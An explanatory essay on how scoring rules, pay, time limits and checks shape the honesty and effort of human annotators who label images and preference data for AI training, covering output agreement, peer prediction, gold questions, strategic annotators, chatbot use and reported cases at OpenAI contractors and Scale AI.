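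Players also learned what sort of partner to expect. *safe search is off*, a column on Vocabulary.com, describes how its writer first looked for the perfect label but soon settled for whatever the partner was most likely to type. The columnist came to imagine that partner as a man in his twenties who knew pop culture and perhaps not much else. The column suggests that the winning labels for a picture of the Brandenburg Gate would be words like "stone", "sky" and "tourists".

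Some players went further and agreed on words that had nothing to do with the image. On Google's version of the game, people began to see "carcinoma", "accretion", "bequeathing" and "congenita" attached to all kinds of pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish had foreseen that a large group might decide to type "a" every time, but they thought cheating unlikely because random pairing gave strangers no chance to settle on a strategy. They also had countermeasures ready, such as pairing suspected cheaters with recordings of earlier games.

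Players discussed the strange words in the comments on a 2006 blog post, Cutts's *Google Image Labeler Game*. One player pasted a list of them into the game and matched on "bequeathing", for a picture that the partner had also labelled "yellow" and "stamp". Another found "diphosphonate" already on an image's banned list, which suggests that an earlier pair had agreed on it. Players blamed spammers, vandals with bots, or Google itself, but nobody in the discussion could prove who had started using the words.

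The words could spread without any conspiracy, though. Players could see what their partner had typed after each round, so anyone who kept seeing "accretion" had some reason to expect it next time and to type it too. One player announced a plan to seed the game with "miscellany", and another tried it.

Google reportedly filtered out the strange words in early 2007. The new scoring in May was aimed at generic labels and would not have stopped a code like this. It might even have encouraged one, because "congenita" is extremely rare and the scoring gave points for rarity whether or not the word fit the image. Jain and Parkes's model leaves out this possibility by assuming that every word a player thinks of is relevant to the image.

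### Matching colleagues on preference labels

The same problem arises well beyond images. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) analyse any scheme in which two people answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which both give the right answer according to their common knowledge, meaning what both know, know that the other knows, and so on. Someone who recognises a woodcock may therefore earn more by typing "bird". There are also equilibria in which the answers have nothing to do with the question, as with "congenita", and they show that these are virtually impossible to eliminate when nobody can check the answers. No other scoring rule can guarantee more than common knowledge without assumptions about what annotators know. Peer prediction rules rely on such assumptions to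 reward honest reports.

For preference labels, the equivalent of the woodcock might be a mistake that only some annotators notice. Suppose one answer recommends bleach for a wool jumper. An annotator knows that bleach would ruin the jumper, but expects 60 percent of colleagues to choose that answer. If matching a randomly chosen colleague pays 50 cents, the annotator can expect to earn 30 cents on average for choosing the bad answer and 20 cents, a third less, for choosing the good one.

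Annotators often disagree because of taste rather than error. Suppose 60 annotators in 100 prefer a brisk answer and 40 prefer a warm one. If they all label honestly, two annotators chosen at random will agree about 52 percent of the time. If everyone can tell which answer is more popular and picks it, agreement rises to 100 percent, but the data no longer show that 40 people preferred the warm answer. Anyone judging the labels by inter-annotator agreement would think they had improved greatly. Yet a reward model fitted to the honest labels would score the brisk answer only about 0.4 points higher, while training on the unanimous labels would keep widening the gap for as long as it continued.

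Researchers increasingly want to keep this kind of disagreement. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a method for balancing the number of test items against the number of raters per item, so that benchmarks capture the nuance of human disagreement. More raters help measure a split in opinion, but not if each one is guessing what the majority will say.

Having only two options makes the problem worse. Waggoner and Chen consider what happens when each person reasons about what the other will say, then about what the other expects them to say, and so on. If the question asks for an average, this reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer. If the question has only two possible answers, it can lead both people to the one they know is almost certainly wrong. An annotator might prefer the brisk answer and believe a colleague does too, but still choose the warm one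 because they suspect the colleague expects it.

### When the obvious answer is the honest one

The ESP game is a good defence of output agreement because it mostly worked. Players could type anything, yet independent judges found their words useful 85 percent of the time. If a picture shows a dog, "dog" is both the correct label and the best guess at what a stranger will type. Eickhoff and colleagues' web-search game also rewarded agreement, and its labels were no worse than the plain task's until the game sped up.

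More generally, labeling honestly is the best way to earn the reward when an annotator's own view is the best available clue to what a colleague will choose. Whichever of the two answers the annotator prefers, they must think the colleague is more likely than not to choose it too.

Rewarding agreement can favor honest labels even on matters of taste, as long as annotators know little about one another. An annotator who considers every possible split of opinion between A and B equally likely, and then finds that they prefer B, should estimate a two-thirds chance that an honest colleague will choose B too. The honest label is then also the one more likely to be rewarded. But an annotator who has learned that about 60 percent of colleagues prefer A on similar pairs gains almost nothing from consulting their own taste, and should pick A regardless to maximize their reward. Agreement scoring may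 therefore work better on newcomers than on experienced annotators, and showing people their colleagues' choices after each pair would gradually make it less effective by teaching them what their colleagues prefer.

Rewarding annotators for agreement makes sense for questions such as whether an answer is in French or gives out someone's phone number, because any careful reader will reach the same conclusion and expect others to do so. Rewarding agreement works badly when annotators choose between two poems, and worse still when an answer contains a medical error that only one annotator in ten would recognise.

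Even for simple factual questions, rewarding agreement produces correct answers only when the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. One commenter on Cutts's post imagined a photograph of a dog with the word "cat" printed underneath. Once "dog" is banned, two players in a hurry will both type "cat".

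## Scoring rules that reward honest judgement, and how collusion defeats them

An organiser can avoid paying for easy agreement in two main ways. One is to pay annotators for getting gold questions right. The other is peer prediction, a family of scoring rules that compare annotators with one another but try to pay nothing for agreement that took no thought. Peer prediction needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for preference labels, but it is much easier to defeat than gold questions.

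### What a gold question has to pay

Suppose that reading two answers carefully costs an annotator 10 cents' worth of effort. Careful annotators get 80 percent of gold questions right, and people who click at random get 50 percent. If a share p of the items are gold questions, and each correct answer to one earns a bonus b, careful reading is worthwhile when

p × b × (0.80 - 0.50) ≥ 10 cents

so p × b has to be at least 33 cents. If one item in 20 is a gold question, the bonus must be about $6.67. If one in five is, $1.67 will do. Either way, the bonuses cost the organiser about 27 cents per item on average. Using fewer gold questions leaves more room for new labels, but it makes each annotator's pay more of a lottery.

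The condition is a simple case of a result in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). In their scheme, annotators receive a flat payment for every item that nobody checks. An annotator's pay doesn't depend on colleagues' answers, so careful, honest labelling is the best choice whatever everyone else does.

Companies may prefer a pass mark to a bonus per question. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract with a base salary and a single bonus for anyone whose gold answers pass a test. More gold questions measure accuracy better, but they can also let a capable annotator make less effort with little risk of losing the bonus. An annotator who could get 90 percent right might prefer to make less effort and get 80. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of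 14, this cuts the chance of a bonus from 99.8 to 91 percent. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 70, an annotator getting 80 percent right still has a 99.4 percent chance, so there is almost no reason to try harder.

The company therefore has to set the pass mark close to the accuracy it wants, so some annotators who work at exactly that level will fail through bad luck. In the model of Liu, Cai and colleagues, that risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the risk by a factor of about 2.4. If annotators' effort were fixed, the risk would fall exponentially. The proof assumes that annotators dislike risk and can adjust their effort by small amounts. Paying in proportion to the number of correct gold answers avoids a sharp cutoff, but gives the company less control over how hard people work.

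### Recognising the gold

A gold question is useless as an incentive if annotators can spot it and save their effort for it. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that gold questions need nearly certain answers and should look like the rest of the work. They suggest choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and having experts filter them. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, a reward model agreed with the existing labels for more than 90 percent of the pairs in the tenth it was most confident about.

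The experts' part matters because those pairs are usually easy. An annotator could pass by skimming, then also skim the close comparisons that the developer would learn most from. A reward model that favours long answers may also select gold questions that an annotator could pass just by picking on length.

They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Each person judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold, and got a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both gold pairs right. The gold pairs looked ordinary for 45 people, while the other 45 saw the same pairs with an instruction saying which answer to select. Among people with ordinary-looking gold pairs, those who passed got 92.2 percent of the other seven pairs right, and those who failed got 81.1 percent. With the instruction, the figures were 90.3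 and 83.3 percent. Ordinary-looking gold pairs seem to separate careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better, though the groups were small. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

Gold sets are limited in size, and Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who pool information can infer which questions belong to them. But they also found that workers who learned which questions were probably gold spent more time on those without neglecting the others, and overall quality rose.

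Some organisers reveal the gold questions so that annotators can learn from them. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports experiments on tasks such as object detection, where some items take far more work than others. Testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality up better than either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses helped further. Gold questions can therefore work partly as training and as a reminder that somebody is checking. This is reassuring for tasks with known answers, but annotators who keep trying after a visible test may be doing so because they expect more tests.

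When the choice between two answers is a matter of taste, there may be no correct label to check annotators against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, and analyses how such checks combine with bonus contracts, using real preference data alongside theory. These checks can expose random clicking, but they miss an annotator who always picks the longer answer, because those choices are consistent.

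### Paying for more than the expected agreement

The Bayesian truth serum, introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), is a scoring rule in which people give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted. Suppose 40 percent of annotators prefer a warm answer to a brisk one, but the average prediction was 30 percent. The warm answer then scores better, even though most people chose the other. Someone who prefers the warm answer has reason to expect this, because their own preference suggests that others are underestimating its popularity.

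The guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer the same question, but a preference pair may get only one or two labels. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) presents a rule that works with a few labels per item and doesn't require predictions. The rule relies on each annotator labelling many items.

The rule works as follows for choices between A and B. It pairs an annotator with a colleague who labelled one of the same items. If they chose the same answer on that item, they get 1 point, and otherwise 0. The organiser then looks at other items, some labelled only by the annotator and some only by the colleague, and finds the share of A answers each gave there. Call these shares f₁ and f₂. Two people who chose at random with those frequencies would agree at a rate of f₁f₂ + (1 - f₁)(1 - f₂), so the rule subtracts that amount:

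score = agreement on the shared item - [f₁f₂ + (1 - f₁)(1 - f₂)]

An annotator's total is the sum over all their items, multiplied by a sum of money large enough to cover the effort.

Suppose two honest annotators are each right 80 percent of the time, on items where A and B are equally likely to be right. They are both right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent of the time, so they agree on 68 percent of shared items. Each says A half the time, so their expected agreement by chance is 50 percent, and they average 0.68 - 0.50 = 0.18 points. Two people who always answer A would get the maximum score under plain output agreement, but here they score 1 - 1 = 0 because their expected agreement is also 100 percent.

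| What both annotators do | Plain agreement | Multi-task score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always answer A | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 1 | 0.50 |

The numerator of Cohen's kappa uses the same subtraction. At $1 a point, each member of the honest pair would earn 18 cents per item, enough to cover 10 cents of effort. The reward shrinks when one answer is usually right. If A were right 90 percent of the time, the honest pair would average only about 0.065 points each, and the organiser would have to pay nearly three times as much per point to keep their earnings at 18 cents. In preference labelling, the organiser can avoid this problem by shuffling which answer appears as A, but the problem remains in tasks such as flagging rare harmful content.

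Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone works hard and reports honestly, nobody can gain by doing otherwise, and that no other equilibrium pays better. If each item also has even a small chance of being labelled by a trusted person, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium. The proofs assume that each item has a right answer, that partners don't know who they are paired with, and that an annotator who makes no effort knows nothing about the item.

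### Cheap signals that everyone can see

The last assumption fails whenever annotators can compare the answers at a glance. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer can earn a perfect kappa, and they also defeat this rule. If length is unrelated to which answer appears as A, they score 1 - 0.5 = 0.5. At $1 a point, they earn 50 cents per item for almost no work, while the honest pair are left with 8 cents once their effort is deducted. If length is also unrelated to quality, an annotator who starts reading carefully while the other still goes by length will average zero, so neither has a reason to stop.

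The problem goes well beyond this one rule. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown model people who can judge an item's quality with effort, and can all see some irrelevant feature of it without effort. Their example is a student grading a classmate's essay by its length or formatting. They consider rules that score people only against one another, don't require the organiser to know how their judgements are distributed, and work for three or more people. They prove that for every such rule, there are situations in which everybody would be better off reporting the irrelevant feature.

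The proof relies mainly on the fact that the organiser sees only the reports. If people report the easily judged feature in the same pattern as they would have reported quality, the rule must pay them the same, and they are better off because they have saved the effort of judging quality. A cleverer formula can't distinguish the two cases without information from outside the group.

Spot checks provide that information. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that adding peer prediction on the remaining items never reduces the number of checks needed, compared with spot checks and flat pay, and can increase it. Their proof requires a condition that every suitable peer-prediction rule they knew of meets.

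The earlier numbers show why. Suppose an expert checks some items, and annotators earn $2 for matching the expert. If everything else earns flat pay, careful reading becomes worthwhile once the expert checks 17 percent of items. If the multi-task rule replaces the flat pay at $1 a point, the expert must check 46 percent before honest annotators earn as much as a group that judges by length. If the group already judges by length, the share must reach 55 percent before any one member would gain by stopping alone. The shares are higher because the reward from spot checks must exceed what peer prediction pays annotators for judging by length together.

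This is a strong argument for gold questions when somebody can judge the items reliably. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale required, but they did not account for annotators all taking the same shortcut. However, the comparison counts only the checks and treats the rewards as free, which suits course grades and points better than cash. If an expert and an annotator can reasonably disagree about an item, such as a poem, rewarding a match with the expert teaches annotators to guess the expert's taste.

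### What paid players did

In many peer-prediction rules, some uninformative strategies pay more than honesty. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes this weakness as typical. These strategies are a danger only if people find them, and *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether paid workers would. It used a rule by Jurca and Faltings, in which a table sets each person's payment based on their own report and the reports of others.

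The experiment had 1,988 players in 861 games on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, the group visited a house on Halloween, and each player privately received M&M's or gummy bears. One type of house gave out M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, so a player's own candy was a clue to what the others had. A clown then asked each player which candy they had received, and the instructions made clear that players could claim either candy. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. Each player earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which could be between 10 cents and $1.50.

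In the first version, a group of honest players would average 91 cents a round, while a group that always claimed M&M's would get $1.50. The share of games in which everyone used the M&M's strategy rose from 8 percent at the start to about 46 percent at the end. A third of players used it throughout, another third switched to it, and about 15 percent were honest throughout. The researchers then paid the same for both candies, hoping that players wouldn't know which to choose. But 36 percent of games still settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

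Two further versions made it unprofitable for everyone to claim the same candy. In the first, a player could earn more by claiming a different candy from the others. In the second, the game paid 15 cents when everyone claimed the same candy and 50 when everyone was honest. Both changes largely stopped groups from settling on one candy, but no game settled on honesty in either version. Only 20 percent of players were honest throughout in the first version, and 16 percent in the second. When players received a flat 90 cents a round and played alone, two thirds were honest for the whole game.

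This experiment is good evidence that small groups can coordinate within minutes without talking, but weaker evidence that flat pay beats peer prediction for labelling. Players knew which candy they had without any work, so honesty was the easiest choice under flat pay, whereas annotators on flat pay can save time by not reading. The flat-pay players also had no partners to watch, so the payment rule was not the only difference. The multi-task rule would have paid nothing for always claiming the same candy, and players had no feature like length to coordinate on instead. Coordination should also be slower in large pools with changing partners, although annotators could independently reach the same shortcut if it is as obvious as length.

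Peer prediction has done better in some other settings. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by John and colleagues in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when their incentives depended on the Bayesian truth serum. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from lists where a third of the items didn't exist. Paying by the score made people more truthful. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that peer prediction on an online polling platform performed about as well as prediction markets, in which people trade on outcomes. The two truth-serum studies asked people what they already knew about themselves, so they don't show whether such a score would get someone to read two long answers.

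### Annotators who want to steer the model

All these schemes assume that annotators want to earn money and save effort. Some recent research considers annotators who work carefully but misreport their judgements to influence the model.

In Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, annotators state how likely one answer is to be the preferred one, and the developer combines their reports using weights. Annotators want as much weight as possible. After each round, the developer learns which answer customers actually preferred and updates each weight:

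new weight = old weight × (1 - α × average squared error)

where α controls how harshly errors count. Squared error makes honesty the best policy. Someone who believes there is a 70 percent chance that customers will prefer A has an expected error of 0.21 if they say 70 percent, and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100. Over time, the developer's average loss approaches that of the most accurate annotator, which Hao and Duan prove doesn't generally happen with equal weights.

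The method depends on customers eventually revealing the answer for every pair, which effectively makes every pair a gold question with a delayed answer. In the model, annotators' goal is to gain weight. But an annotator with a particular cause might judge most pairs honestly to build up weight, then use it on the few pairs they care about. The researchers tested the method only in simulations, with randomly generated preferences for annotators and customers.

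*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that annotators care about how the final model behaves. One of its examples can be adapted to two annotators, where the first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. The model can write in a mixed style, with half a unit of each, or a detailed style, with three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. With honest labels, the mixed style has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75, so the developer chooses it. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their preferences about warmth cancel out. The mixed style then appears to be worth only 0.5, and the developer chooses the detailed one. The first annotator gains a quarter of a unit and the second loses half.

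A learning method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But with k annotators, any strategyproof method can achieve only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, because it must in effect either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options.

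The paper's compromise is to estimate each annotator's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. If three annotators value warmth at 0, 1 and 1, and the first claims to value it at -10, the average becomes negative but the median is still 1. With enough data from each annotator, misreporting gains them very little. If there are also many annotators, the result approaches the best possible. This requires preferences to be simple weighted sums of known features, and the model to be able to adjust each feature independently. The paper offers proofs but no simulations or trials with people.

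Hao and Duan reach the opposite conclusion about the median because their annotators have a different goal. Each wants the developer to use their own report, so a median rule encourages them to give whatever number they expect from the others, much as players of the ESP game converged on "man" and "tree".

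## How paid annotators respond to pay, deadlines and checks

Most paid annotators work under simpler terms than these scoring rules. A company pays them by the task or the hour, often limits their time, and has someone check some of their work. The best evidence on how people respond to such terms comes from experiments on small tasks with known answers. The evidence on feedback work at AI companies comes mostly from leaked documents, surveys and interviews with anonymous sources, which show that some practices occur but rarely how often.

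### What more money buys

Mason and Watts (2009) asked people on Mechanical Turk to put images in order or find words in a puzzle. They varied the pay and let people stop whenever they liked. People on higher rates did more tasks but did not do them any better. Paying only for completed sets of tasks produced more work than paying for each item, at a lower overall rate of pay.

Ho, Suri and colleagues' *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) found that money can improve quality in some cases. The researchers paid 1,000 people 50 cents each to look for spelling mistakes in an article with 20 added typos. Some people heard nothing about a bonus, some were told they would get an extra dollar whatever they did, and some could earn the dollar by finding 75 percent of the typos that other people found. Both offers led people to find about 1.3 more typos on average, but the conditional bonus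 cost less, at 97 cents a person in total compared with $1.50.

Surprisingly, even the unconditional dollar helped. Ho and colleagues think this is because people on Mechanical Turk never regard their pay as certain. Whoever posted the task can reject the work, and the worker then loses the fee and gets a lower approval rating. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments*, which reports two experiments with Mechanical Turk workers recruited at different rates, also notes that workers know this and behave accordingly. To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues told half the participants that finding a single typo was enough to secure the base pay. Among people with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. A larger fixed payment can therefore make people more careful if they are unsure how good their work has to be. The researchers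 suggest that earlier studies found no such effect because the tasks were easy or the instructions had already made the standard clear.

Vague standards also helped in a second experiment. One group could earn the bonus by finding five typos, and a second group by finding a quarter of the typos that other people found, which could not be more than five. The second group found 1.9 more typos on average. People who had to find every typo that others found did not do significantly better than people offered no bonus, perhaps because some gave up. The size of the bonus also mattered, since five cents had almost no effect.

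The researchers also tried a dollar bonus on three other tasks:

| Task | Effect of the bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | About 1.3 more found | Yes, by 0.42 typos a minute |
| Spotting differences between images | More correct answers than with any fixed payment | Yes, by 0.17 answers a minute |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant effect | No |
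| Transcribing accented speech | No significant effect | No |

People without a bonus already got 95 percent of the handwriting right, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75 percent of the speech right, but a one-dollar bonus doesn't make an unfamiliar accent easier to understand. Ho and colleagues advise organisers to run a small trial on fixed pay first, and to offer a bonus only if people who spend longer do better work. This advice is based on a pattern across four tasks, but it seems sensible. Extra time probably helps people check a medical answer against a reliable source, as it does when they look for typos. It may not help them choose between two competent poems, and the organiser would have no measure of quality to compare with the time spent.

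An earlier experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes. Ho and colleagues say it showed little variation in quality and attribute this to the small bonuses, which were three cents on top of 30. But two schemes stood out. According to the experimenters' own summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers each added almost half a correct answer to the 2.08 that people averaged without them, a gain of nearly a quarter. The abstract of *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* credits the improvement to making people think about their peers' answers while money was at stake. The questions had correct answers, and rewarding agreement is safest in that case.

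The basis for pay can matter as much as the amount. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared several ways of paying workers for a citizen-science task. Workers' accuracy and speed differed between schemes that cost about the same, and paid workers could match the volunteers.

### Timers, waiting and the value of keeping the job

Commercial feedback work adds pressures that these short experiments lacked. In 2025, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce effective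 pay to about $11.75 an hour.

More than half of the respondents who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The survey is therefore better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are. It also recorded workers' opinions about accuracy without checking their labels.

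One rater who worked on Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that her time limit had fallen from 30 minutes a task to 15. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that quotes the investigation, says she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response in that time. Suppose reading takes two minutes and the response makes 20 factual claims. The old limit left 84 seconds to check each claim, and the new one leaves 39. A rater who can't check them all has to choose a few, or judge by how confident the answer sounds. A time limit gives raters a reason to rush even when they are paid by the hour.

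Unstable work also gives people less reason to be careful. Suppose that skipping the fact-checking saves an annotator $3 worth of effort on each task and carries a one percent chance of losing the job. Checking is worthwhile only if the job is worth at least $300 more to the annotator than the next best option. If the job pays $15 an hour and the alternative pays $14, the annotator must expect at least 300 more hours of work, or about ten weeks at 29 hours a week. At $20 an hour, 50 hours is enough. If the project may stop the day after tomorrow, as it did for the journalist on Mercor's project, neither wage is enough. The job's extra value is the difference in hourly pay multiplied by the hours of work left, which may be why a slightly higher rate on a very short contract achieves little.

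The risk of losing pay is a good incentive only if it depends on the quality of the work. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, notes that some online platforms pay for a task only if the client approves the result. Ho and colleagues found that workers took extra care under similar conditions. But being careful offers less protection if clients also reject good work or end contracts without explanation. In *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026), contractors complain of long hours, chaotic scheduling and opaque dismissals.

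Game elements rarely appear in these accounts of commercial work. The closest parallel in the experiments is Mason and Watts's payment for completed sets, which resembles a weekly target. If a company offered a $50 bonus for finishing 40 tasks by Sunday, someone who had done 37 by Sunday evening would earn nearly $17 for each of the last three, however carelessly they did them. This would encourage them to rush when they were most tired.

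### How often annotators use chatbots

Besides choosing between answers, many annotators write prompts, model answers or explanations, and a chatbot can write all of these for them. The first well-known estimate, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), was that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk had used AI to summarise an abstract. More recent estimates vary too widely for a single rate to be useful.

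Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8 percent of people on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. Everyone earned $1.25 for the five-minute survey and had an approval rate above 98 percent on their platform.

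Each group had only about 50 people, and the Mechanical Turk figure probably reflects one badly compromised marketplace more than annotators in general. Two fifths of the people there had closely related internet addresses, so they may have been working together. Some who said they had used AI may have been clicking at random. The Prolific figure could be too low, because the method misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer or uses one for only some questions. Everyone on Prolific denied using AI, including the few the researchers had flagged. In another study, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), 34 percent of people on Prolific said they used AI for open-ended questions.

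Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked researchers about AI use in crowdsourcing. Of 100 who had collected written answers this way, 44 had seen AI-written ones. This is a share of researchers, so it doesn't show how many annotators use AI. The signs these 44 mentioned most were a style that sounded like AI and unusually fast work. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the rest, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. The difference could be due to chance, but it hints that some people use chatbots to save effort rather than time, and a company that looks only for fast work would miss them.

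Blocking AI use is difficult. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues directly asked crowd workers not to use AI and showed them the text to be summarized as an image so that they couldn't copy it (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Estimated use fell from 28 to 16 percent. The AI-written summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones but were much more alike. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk but still suspected at least 27.5 percent of people of using AI. They also found that 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. About one in seven left no record of their typing, which suggests that they had tampered with the page.

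All these figures are for written answers, whereas a preference label is a single click. An annotator could paste two long responses into a chatbot, ask which is better and click on its choice, and the label would contain no wording that could reveal this. The rates measured for written text therefore can't be assumed to hold for preference data.

If a company judges annotators by how well they match trusted human labels, someone who secretly copies a chatbot could outscore someone who tries honestly. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers in the United States classified texts, with copying disabled and several checks for bots. They agreed with other human annotators less often than AI models did. On a factual question, the copied label may well be more accurate. But when the developer wants to know what people prefer, the copied label records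 a machine's preference, and by Lambert's estimates it costs at least a hundred times as much as asking the machine directly.

### The OpenAI contractors

The clearest recent evidence of AI use in commercial feedback work comes from the news site 404 Media. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said people had lost their work for using AI. One said it happened "all the time", and another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid using AI to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

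The documents contain the rules, and Mercor confirms that it removes people. The evidence on how common the practice is comes from the impressions of a few anonymous people, who would naturally remember the cases that ended in dismissal.

One document instructs the contractors who review other contractors' work. It tells them not to use AI detectors such as GPTZero, because these are unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Some arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose that 8 percent of annotators use AI, and that a certain stock phrase appears in half of their tasks but only a tenth of everyone else's. If a reviewer sees the phrase in one task, the chance that the annotator used AI is

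(0.08 × 0.5) / (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

so a reviewer who acted on that clue would be wrong more than two thirds of the time. If the phrase turns up in five of the annotator's ten tasks, the chance rises to about 93 percent. This assumes that each task is an independent clue, though, and an honest person who happens to like the phrase will use it everywhere. The more consistent someone's natural style is, the stronger the false evidence against them.

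The document also tells reviewers not to say why they suspect someone, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. The concern is justified, since one participant in Xu and Malkin's survey pasted a chatbot's answer that included the words "Ask ChatGPT" from a pop-up button, then deleted those words before submitting. But secrecy also harms honest annotators. Someone who loses a contract without an explanation can't correct a mistake, and colleagues who hear about it can only guess what to avoid. They might work more slowly or make their writing less polished to avoid suspicion, and neither would improve the data. According to one contractor, people often post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI-written, so workers are already discussing the signs with each other.

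A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, gave Cox a more worrying account. This person either chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too. This is one anonymous claim that nobody has compared with the labels, but it shows why the usual picture of annotators as lazy is incomplete. Better pay might persuade a lazy annotator to read the answers, but a saboteur already reads them to find the worst one.

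Deliberately reversing choices also does more damage than clicking at random. Suppose honest annotators choose the better answer 80 percent of the time. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, overall accuracy falls to 77 percent. If that annotator instead judges as well as the others and then reverses every choice, it falls to 74 percent. Gold questions would expose consistent reversal faster than random clicking, since the saboteur would fail four out of five. When the choice between two answers is a matter of taste, nobody could tell sabotage from an unusual preference.

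### Spam and traded accounts at Scale AI

The earlier case of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, involved much cruder cheating. Its Bulba Experts programme was meant to provide Google with work by specialists. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine report on internal documents about the programme. According to the documents, it received large amounts of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

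Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because there were too few people to catch them, and that some who were removed returned by disguising their location. A former manager said there were no background checks, even on projects that required particular degrees, and recalled receiving 800 spammers in one batch. Supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, an AI detector, but OpenAI's reviewers must now avoid such tools.

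Scale called the story inaccurate and said the documents showed that it had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because documents about spam arriving at Scale don't show how much of it reached Google. Settling the question would require an audit of the delivered data, which neither Inc.'s documents nor Scale's reply provides. The programme was paying people for worthless work even if the filters removed all of it before delivery.

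Scale's filters also penalised contractors who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets, accidentally left open to the public, that rated contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Other files named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". The spreadsheets were in effect a leaderboard that only managers were meant to see, and contractors' jobs were at stake. No public figures show how often the ratings were right.

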